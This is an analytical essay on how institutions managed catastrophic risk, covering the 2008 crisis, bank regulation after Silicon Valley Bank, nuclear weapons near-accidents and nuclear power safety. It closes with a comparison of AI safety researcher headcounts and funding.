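Few critics deny that the world escaped a second depression, but they object to the slow recovery and the large losses. Quartz's *How globalization saved the world in 2008* reports that American employment took until 2014 to return to its earlier level, and that even then the share of people with jobs was far below its old trend. Drezner himself admitted in the same article that the performance was "sub-optimal". Cardiff Garcia, in a review quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, asked whether it was good enough, given the slow recovery and lower median incomes in the United States. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the crisis had cost the country between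 $6 trillion and $14 trillion in lost output. Greece lost about a quarter of its output over several years.

The recovery was also unequal. Washington rescued the biggest banks within weeks. Its main scheme to reduce mortgage payments aimed to help three to four million homeowners, but by the end of 2011 it had permanently lowered payments for fewer than a million. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, argues that global institutions could not cope adequately with the crisis, and that this drove Brazil, Russia, India and China to work together on reforming them.

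Governments handled the 2008 crisis better than they handled the Depression, which is a low standard. But a collapse on the scale of the 1930s was a real possibility in 2008, and the response was adequate to prevent it, though not to bring about a healthy recovery. Lessons from the Depression helped. Deposit insurance, created in 1933, kept most ordinary savers from rushing to withdraw their money. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, was known as an academic for his research on the bank failures of the 1930s.

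The same officials who had missed the danger in 2007 handled the emergency fairly well in 2008. They did better because by then everyone could see the problem, it was clear who had to act, and delay was plainly worse than any remedy on offer, not because they had become wiser. They also had an unusually powerful remedy, since a central bank can create as much money as it needs in an afternoon. There may be no comparable remedy after an AI disaster.

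### Did the banks become safer?

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners instead of from depositors and lenders. Suppose a bank funds $100 of loans with $4 of capital and $96 of borrowing. If it loses $5 on the loans, it owes more than it owns and fails. With $10 of capital, it survives the same loss. Before 2008, some large banks had very little capital for their size. In 2010, regulators from the main economies agreed on much stricter standards, known as Basel III, and the largest American banks roughly doubled their capital over the following decade.

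The new rules faced their first severe test in March 2020, when covid hit. No large American bank failed, and banks continued to lend. Governments helped them a lot by sending money to households and firms that might otherwise have defaulted. Regulators had made the banks safer, but much of the risk was now elsewhere in the financial system. Investors panicked and rushed to withdraw from money market funds, as they had in 2008, and even the market for US government bonds stopped working properly. The Fed bought about $1 trillion of those bonds within weeks and revived its swap lines.

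### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, failed in two days. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because buyers can get a better return on new ones. SVB could wait for its bonds to regain their full value, but only if customers kept their money in the bank. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of deposits were uninsured, and that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, the day after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. The bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

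That weekend the government promised to repay every depositor, and the Fed created a new lending scheme for other banks. The emergency response was again quick and largely successful.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed. It found that SVB's managers had failed to manage basic risks. The Fed's supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and when they did find problems, they did too little to get them fixed. SVB had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it collapsed, three times the average for similar banks. The Fed also blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after Congress relieved banks of some regulation in 2018. But it accepted that stricter requirements might not have saved SVB (RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of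 SVB*, 2023).

Michelle Bowman, who took charge of supervision at the Fed in 2025, ordered another review from a consulting firm, Starling. According to its initial findings, which she announced in September 2026, supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. They hesitated because they were afraid to act unless they were certain, and because it was unclear who could decide. Starling did not think the looser rules had caused the delay.

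Neither review is entirely independent of the policy argument. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, wanted stricter rules, and Bowman wants lighter ones. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, noted that the initial findings reassessed three earlier government reviews. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) suggested that the reassessment might waste public money, and an earlier letter from the committee noted that two official reviews had criticized the looser rules.

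Barr's and Starling's reviews agree that supervisors were too slow to deal with problems they had found or should have found. Few regulators believed Rajan's warning in 2005. At SVB, the Fed's own staff had put warnings in writing, but the bank failed before anyone made it act on them.

### Two decades on

In 2023 American regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%, but they dropped the plan after the banks lobbied hard against it. In March 2026 they proposed a 4.8% cut instead (Roland, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, 2026). Smaller banks would get larger cuts, of up to 7.8% (American Banker, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). The Fed's meeting on the proposal opened with a statement that it had been "almost two decades since the crisis" (Federal Reserve, *Open Board Meeting Transcript*,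 2026). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected to complete the new rules soon, and *Lazít a Fed* (Portfolio, 2026) reported that this would probably happen by the end of the year.

These cuts are small compared with the capital banks added after 2008. A bank that had to hold $12 of capital for every $100 of risk-adjusted assets would now have to hold about $11.42. RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) notes that capital would remain substantially above its pre-crisis level. Some rules probably needed revising after so long. The plan also applies a lesson from SVB by requiring certain large banks to count unrealised gains and losses on some of their bonds as part of their capital, according to the OCC (2026), a bank regulator.

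Regulators are also relaxing safeguards other than capital rules. In November 2025 they eased a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow. The Fed also runs an annual stress test to estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed had voted 6–1 to seek comments on the scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years. These changes should make the test fairer and more predictable, but they may also make it easier for banks to prepare for the test instead of for a recession. Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing financial regulation*, said that most jurisdictions had carried out reviews similar to those in the United States.

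The Fed also announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. Bowman wants the remaining staff to concentrate on serious financial risks, and in December 2026 regulators changed the bank rating system to focus on "material" risks (Hill, 2026, *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*). Bowman has also introduced monthly reports to senior officials on problems that banks have not fixed. If Starling is right that supervisors hesitated because nobody clearly had the authority to decide, these reports may help more than the extra staff did. But supervisors were afraid to act without certainty in 2022, and the cuts will leave fewer people to gather the evidence they need.

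## How did institutions handle nuclear weapons and nuclear power?

Governments knew nuclear weapons were dangerous because they built them to be, whereas bank supervisors have to find risks hidden in other people's accounts. In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, scientists on the Manhattan Project warned that using the bomb without an international agreement would probably start an arms race. The builders of nuclear power meant it to be safe, and its dangers came from accidents that companies and regulators often preferred not to think about.

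### The plan to give up the bomb

The American government took the warning seriously enough to propose a remedy within a year of Hiroshima. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal suggested that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one, but if only the authority could run such plants, anyone else who built one would obviously be breaking the rules. The financier Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations, and that America would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

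The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and inspections later. Each side's plan put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while only America had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required America to destroy its bombs before inspections began. Two countries that trusted each other enough might have reached a deal, as in a stag hunt. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may never have intended to accept any version. The talks were deadlocked by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

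Nathan Sears, the political scientist who argued that great powers treat common dangers as matters of national security, studied ten such cases in work published in 2023, from the control of atomic energy to climate change and AI. In each, somebody tried to persuade the great powers that all of humanity was in danger and that this should come before other concerns. With nuclear weapons, leaders had to weigh the threat that the bomb might destroy everyone against the threat that a rival with more bombs might destroy their own country. Restraint reduces the first threat, but the usual response to the second is a larger arsenal, so a government can't fully pursue both. The attempts at persuasion failed when leaders put national security first.

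Sears also found at least partial successes, including the ozone treaty, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the ban on biological weapons. It's hard to tell from these cases whether thinking in national terms caused the failures. Leaders may have talked about national security because they had good reasons not to trust one another. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing the biological weapons ban in 1972. The ozone layer was also an easier problem, because no army depended on CFCs.

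### Four close calls

Without an agreement, each side tried to deter the other by being ready to retaliate at any moment, which made accidents more likely. In 1958 America's Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because a new type of bomb needed four separate mechanisms to set it off. But a study the next year at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and safety parts, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

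On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out the pins that kept one bomb inert. Its generator supplied power, its parachute opened, and the bomb sent the signal to fire when it hit the ground. A single switch, which the crew had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. The second bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside, and its high-voltage battery had never charged.

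Some people doubt that the first bomb was close to exploding. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, replied that they were confusing it with another lost bomb, which may have had no nuclear core, or repeating a general point about how hard it is to set off a bomb by accident. That point didn't apply, because the bomb had begun its normal firing sequence. The best evidence comes from Sandia's weapons engineers, who pointed out in a film for their own staff that switches of this kind had moved by accident in some thirty other incidents. We can't calculate the odds from that without knowing how many switches never moved. An engineer could fairly say that the last safeguard worked, but it is alarming that preventing an explosion depended on it alone.

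The story of the Soviet submarine B-59 rests on memories that differ. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy was hunting the submarine and dropping practice depth charges to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version, from the radio officer Vadim Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky lost his temper under water and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked him out of it.

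Two other officers placed the worst moment after B-59 surfaced. According to Peace News, which drew on the historian Serhii Plokhy, an American aircraft fired tracer bullets near the submarine and dropped blinding flares. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried below and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. The signals officer followed him down but got stuck in the hatchway with his searchlight. Arkhipov, who was still above, saw an American destroyer signalling an apology and called off the preparations. In the National Security Archive (2022) account, the blocked stairway delayed Savitsky, and his order never reached the torpedo officer.

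None of these witnesses was on the conning tower, the raised platform where Savitsky and Arkhipov stood. Arkhipov described the incident publicly only once, in 1997. He confirmed that the captain was blinded and confused and might have dived and used his weapons, but avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo or his own part in events. So it seems likely that Savitsky gave the order and that Arkhipov helped to stop it, but nobody can say how close the crew came to firing. The commanders left the incident out of the draft report they prepared for Moscow that winter, so the Soviet navy could hardly learn from it.

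On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The alert ended after six minutes, when satellites had failed to confirm any launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that technicians had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD never managed to reproduce the fault. Officials told reporters that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake.

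Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that during the November alarm an aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president, Gates wrote, when Odom called again to say the alarm was false. But Odom's memo to Brzezinski, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), describes a 4 a.m. call on 3 October about a single missile supposedly heading for the sea off Oregon. Gates may have combined two false alarms. The November alarm would still be real, but his account of the phone call is in doubt.

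Two more false alarms followed in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in routine messages about incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD kept its fighters on the ground this time, which suggests it had learned from earlier false alarms. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, warned President Carter to expect more false alarms but promised that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, cites a Senate report to argue that none of these alarms nearly caused a war. His argument is reasonable because other sensors contradicted the computers each time. But staying calm would have been harder if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

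In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Many people credit him with saving the world. Pavel Podvig, an expert on the Soviet arsenal, disagreed on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He argued that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. The alarm also went automatically to at least three higher levels of command, any of which could have recognised the error. At worst, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which would have made retaliation possible without launching any missiles.

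Podvig still thought Petrov had acted bravely and well, and accepted that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command would have removed one barrier to war when each side already assumed the worst about the other's moves. But if Podvig is right about Soviet plans, the much more famous Petrov incident was less dangerous than Goldsboro.

### Two theories of accidents

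The political scientist Scott Sagan used cases like these to compare two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can be much safer than the fallible people in it. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the usual conditions, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and freedom for the people nearest a problem to deal with it. The organisation also has to learn from its mistakes.

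The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, thought that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and where one failure spreads before anyone can work out what is going on. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated.

Suppose a bomb has two safeguards, each of which fails in one accident out of a thousand. If they fail independently, both will fail in one accident out of a million. But if one accident in ten thousand is violent enough to break both at once, the risk that both fail is about a hundred times higher. This is roughly what happened at Goldsboro, where a single crash defeated three of the four safety devices on the first bomb, by the count of a Sandia expert quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2013).

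Sagan expected high reliability theory to do well because the safety record of nuclear weapons looked so good. Instead, he found a series of little-known near-accidents that fit Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, officers at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on several test missiles, then launched another missile from the base in a routine test. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells the story.

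In another of his cases, the Air Force tried to guard against false alarms by keeping a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or it had broken down. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one of them had exploded, it would have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders in America would have seen what looked like a Soviet attack.

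Backups can also make people careless. In August 2007, crews at an air base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear missiles onto a bomber in place of unarmed ones and flew them to Louisiana. Sagan wrote in *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, that nobody had checked because everybody assumed that somebody else would. In this case, the competent people themselves expected other competent people to handle things.

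The two theories are less opposed than they sound, and neither is easy to refute. In each of these cases another layer of protection held, as high reliability theory would predict, but a defender of Perrow's theory can always reply that a catastrophe is only a matter of time. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticised both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They pointed out that the classic studies of reliable organisations covered systems such as air traffic control, which is safe because its designers kept aircraft far apart and divided the sky into separate sectors. That makes it simple and loosely connected, the kind of system Perrow would expect to be safe. But they also thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can remove a hazard altogether instead of adding another safeguard against it.

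The Air Force eventually removed some hazards. It had kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, and it continued to do so after Goldsboro and after a 1966 crash in Spain that scattered plutonium over farmland. It ended the flights only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro. Safety experts then set a target of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental nuclear explosion across the whole arsenal.

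By the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found they could not show whether the weapons met this target. Senior officials reasoned that there was time for more studies because no bomb had ever gone off by accident. Sandia's engineers kept pressing and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department agreed in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history completed in 1986 still listed the same four as a concern. Modern American weapons are much safer, with explosives that tolerate fire and impact and switches designed to fail safely.

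### Fewer warheads, fewer treaties

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is the most important fact in the record, and governments can take some credit for it, however much was luck. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. They later agreed to limit and then reduce their arsenals, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Much of that fall came after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the agreements made it easier for each side to trust that the other was disarming too.

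In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and accept inspections under it. The United States also promised to protect many of them, so they had less need of a bomb. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, so these measures are far from perfect, but Kennedy's forecast is a fair example of what Schubert calls sleepwalk bias.

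These measures made the arms race less dangerous, but Baruch's plan would have prevented it. They also need renewing. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China never joined the treaty and has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020. The great powers protect their weapons from accidents better than they once did, but they no longer limit them together.

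### An industry that inspects itself

Nuclear power companies had a warning before their first famous accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged his colleagues to send its other customers clearer instructions, but nobody did. In March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators again cut back the cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

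Very little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island, and researchers have found no clear harm to public health. Perrow built his theory on the accident and concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Within nine months, the power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends engineers, many of them on loan from rival companies, to inspect every American plant. INPO grades each plant and announces the grades to the assembled chief executives in private.

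Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for the reason companies put up with INPO. After Three Mile Island, they knew that one more bad accident anywhere could close the whole industry, so a badly run plant threatened all its competitors. The threat of lawsuits mattered less, since Congress had capped the industry's liability in 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that the cap limits what victims can recover but doesn't limit the harm.

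Shame didn't always work on its own. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the official regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Rees thought that self-regulation succeeded partly because the companies knew the NRC would step in if it failed. Ostrom's fishermen managed without such a regulator, but they could monitor one another by sight.

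In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, but by the late 1990s it could go a whole year without doing so. Output rose from under 60% of capacity to nearly 90%. The NRC was tightening its rules over the same period, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. These figures are also a better measure of everyday discipline than of the risk of rare disasters. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had suspected a problem there and had let the owner delay an inspection.

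### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet Union had no body like INPO, and its officials treated bad news about reactors as secret. By 1983 specialists knew that the control rods in one common design could briefly increase the power when operators first inserted them, but didn't properly warn the people running the plants. On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a delayed safety test with several protections switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor exploded.

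The authorities waited about a day and a half to evacuate the nearest town and admitted the accident only after a Swedish plant detected the fallout. About thirty people died within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and other estimates are higher. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators. International experts later put much more of the blame on the design, and engineers modified the remaining reactors of that type. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded an association modelled on INPO.

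Japan belonged to that association and had many skilled engineers, which makes Fukushima more troubling. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. The plant could only withstand waves of less than 6 metres. Managers asked for more research. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

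An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in its July 2012 report. It found that TEPCO, the regulators and the government had colluded to avoid stricter rules, and that regulators had known about the tsunami risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made plants prepare to cool their reactors after losing normal power. It told Japanese regulators about this, but they did not pass the information on to plant operators. Kierans and colleagues cite research that describes the Japanese approach as "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'".

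The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. But one engineer's influence mattered more than culture at the Onagawa plant, which stood closer to the earthquake, had the same regulators, and shut down safely. Its owner had built it on much higher ground after the engineer insisted on planning for a very large tsunami.

People knew about the danger before all three accidents, so the industry passes the first test more easily than the second. The American response to Three Mile Island was effective and has lasted for decades. Countries learned much less well from each other's accidents, and each seems to have needed a disaster of its own.

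### Can caution be a failure?

Nuclear power has nevertheless killed few people for the energy it has produced. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. If Chernobyl eventually kills 9,000 people, which is high among the official estimates, those deaths and the roughly 2,300 that Japanese authorities linked to the Fukushima evacuation come to about 0.11 per terawatt-hour. The usual estimate for coal is about 25, mostly from air pollution, so coal is more than two hundred times as deadly. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear.

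Critics of nuclear regulation conclude that the worst failure was too much caution. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. If so, people also died each time rules or public fear stopped a reactor from being built, although nobody investigates the deaths caused by a coal plant's normal operation. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the cold killed more people than the accident had.

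This is a strong argument against closing working plants, but a weaker explanation of why America stopped building them. Orders had largely stopped before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose, and poor management added to the cost of later projects. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Changes to safety rules during construction did make many earlier plants more expensive. But the good safety record also depended on some of those rules, so cheaper plants built under looser rules might have caused more deaths.

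American policy has moved sharply towards critics who consider nuclear regulation too strict. A 2024 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, rewrite its rules in the same time, and reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Department of Energy, which oversees a separate programme of experimental reactors, had cut back its own safety and security rules without first publishing the changes.

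Some of this was overdue, since taking many years to review a safe design protects nobody. A regulator can also review new designs faster and still inspect them strictly. But INPO's inspections worked partly because companies feared the NRC, and the NRC may be less willing to close a plant when its commissioners can lose their jobs for displeasing the president.

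## What do counts of safety researchers and funding show?

When Aschenbrenner complained in March 2023 that nobody was on the ball, he compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning, the methods behind modern AI. He guessed the second figure from the 30,000 people who had attended one machine-learning conference in 2021, supposing that the whole field was at least three times as large. He counted about seven people at OpenAI, out of some 400 employees, working on how to align systems more capable than humans. He thought the company would have hired more but couldn't find them.

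Those numbers are out of date, but counting is still a good way to test the assumption that many capable people must be working on AI risk.

### The 2025 count

The most detailed later attempt, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. It estimates that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and campaigning. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

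The author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on AI safety. The estimates drew on staff pages, LinkedIn and recent publications, but in a reply to a reader the author called the method "an intuitive guess". The technical list has about 70 entries. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with 50 FTEs, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has 31, Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15. Many of the rest are university groups of a dozen people or fewer, and several entries are one person. On the non-technical side, the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, has 50 FTEs, and its nearest American counterpart has 10.

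By these figures, the three companies together employ only about one in seven of the technical researchers. But the company figures are probably among the least reliable. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that Anthropic's number was so low. The author tried to count only teams that work on safety full time, which leaves out, for example, an engineer who spends two days a week on it.

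In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic who works on technical safety objected that the analysis measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and the author agreed. According to the comments, it misses university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, and probably many in Chinese institutes. It also counts some people it shouldn't. The list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but somebody there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. The academic expected the analysis to miss more people than it wrongly included.

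### Why the past keeps growing

In 2022 the author thought there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016. By 2025 the estimate for 2016 had risen to over 100. One reader suggested that this happened because each new count includes people who had already been working in the field for years but had not been counted before. If that pattern continues, the true figure for 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

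This is partly right, because the author had included more organisations. But the author had also changed the method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The 2025 version assumes that each had its present staff from the day it was founded, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Some of the extra people in 2016 therefore come from the new assumption, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

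The same assumption distorts the growth rate, because overstating the early numbers makes later growth look slower. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that technical staff grew by 21% a year. A commenter compared this with their own rough estimate of 30% to 40% for the rest of AI research, and inferred that safety was falling behind. But the analysis's author had found growth of 28% a year with the older, more realistic assumption, so the gap may be small.

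Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If technical staff kept growing by 21%, there would be about 730 by late in the year. That could be far too low, because research training programmes expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026. If each fellow did three months of full-time research, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs, although some programmes are shorter or part-time. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet organisations still struggle to hire. They lack experienced researchers who can supervise beginners, and beginners and supervisors count equally in an FTE total.

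### Almost nobody, or a few hundred?

People also disagree about which work should count. In *PSA*, a short post of 12 June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) claimed that almost nobody was directly working on how to align superintelligent AI. They wrote it after meeting someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, which was pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's; probably a new organisation called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They gave no total, but the 2025 count lists four FTEs at the Alignment Research Center.

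They left out people who test what models can do, assess risks, work on policy, or design controls for models that may be misaligned. They also left out most efforts to make current models behave well. *PSA* doesn't call any of this a mistake, and neither author works on alignment. They later softened the title because they thought the original was needlessly provocative.

One writer, in a long reply, estimated that probably a few hundred people were doing direct alignment research, "fewer than you might think but still far from 'almost nobody'". The estimate included people who study how models generalise from their training, examine what happens inside them, or look for ways to supervise work too difficult for a person to judge. The writer admired the more ambitious research on the original list and accepted that the incremental methods might fail if AI began to improve very quickly, but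 thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that these methods don't help.

The two sides could agree about what every researcher does and still disagree about how many are working on aligning superintelligence, because they disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to it. The people refining current alignment methods are already working on that problem if the methods will carry over, but not if they work only because current models are weak. Another commenter suggested that researchers may only need methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems, provided those systems then have time to work out how to align their successors.

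Experiments can't easily settle this. One commenter accepted that theory without tests has a poor record, but thought that testing an alignment method on a real superintelligence could kill everyone if the method failed. Others argued about how far theory had guided the first nuclear reactors. Physicists understood chain reactions before they built a reactor that could sustain one, though they had to measure many of the quantities they needed. Alignment researchers have many measurements of current models, but no agreed theory for predicting how later models will differ.

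### How many others for each safety researcher?

The ratio that Aschenbrenner made famous depends heavily on the choice of definition. His figure of 100,000 machine-learning researchers also needs updating for comparisons with 2025, since two years of growth at 30% to 40% a year would bring it to roughly 170,000 to 200,000.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used employee profiles to make a much wider estimate, that 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. The figure includes people who adapt and deploy models as well as those who invent new ones, but excludes workers who only use AI.

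Another measure is the share of machine-learning papers that are about AI safety. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 by title and abstract. The model classed 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 (0.3%) as AI safety, compared with 999 of the 11,979 papers from the first two conferences of 2026 (8.3%).

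| Counted as safety | Compared with | Others for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 technical researchers, 2022 | 100,000 machine-learning researchers | about 330 |
| 600 technical researchers, 2025 | 170,000 to 200,000 machine-learning researchers | 280 to 330 |
| 1,100 technical and non-technical staff, 2025 | 519,000 AI developers in the United States | about 470 |
| 300 people in direct alignment research | 170,000 to 200,000 machine-learning researchers | 570 to 670 |
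| 50 people working on superintelligent alignment (an illustrative number) | 170,000 to 200,000 machine-learning researchers | 3,400 to 4,000 |
| 999 safety papers, 2026 | 10,980 other conference papers | 11 |

The rows mix years and countries, so only large differences mean much. The number of technical safety researchers doubled between the first two rows, but the ratio hardly changed because the rest of the field had grown too.

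The surprising last row uses a broad definition, which includes work on stopping users from tricking a chatbot into misbehaving, something any company with customers would want. Of the 2026 papers whose full text was available, only about one in six had a link to any of the safety organisations or funders that the researchers tracked. Most of the others probably came from people whom the 2025 count would miss. A field can also be large by this measure and still have very few people working on a particular part of the problem. Since 2019 there had been 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only 9 on control, although researchers often publish work on control elsewhere.

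### Money

Philanthropists give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide where it goes. Probably well over half comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, and the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. If the foundation changed its priorities, much of the field would have to look for money elsewhere.

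More money would not solve this immediately. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has written that when the foundation isn't doing something useful, there is a good chance nobody has had time to think about it. Good grantmakers are hard to hire because they need to know the field well, and most people who do are already busy working in it.

Governments also pay for some safety work. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made around $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. If philanthropic spending on safety is about $500 million a year, the four companies invested about 800 times as much.

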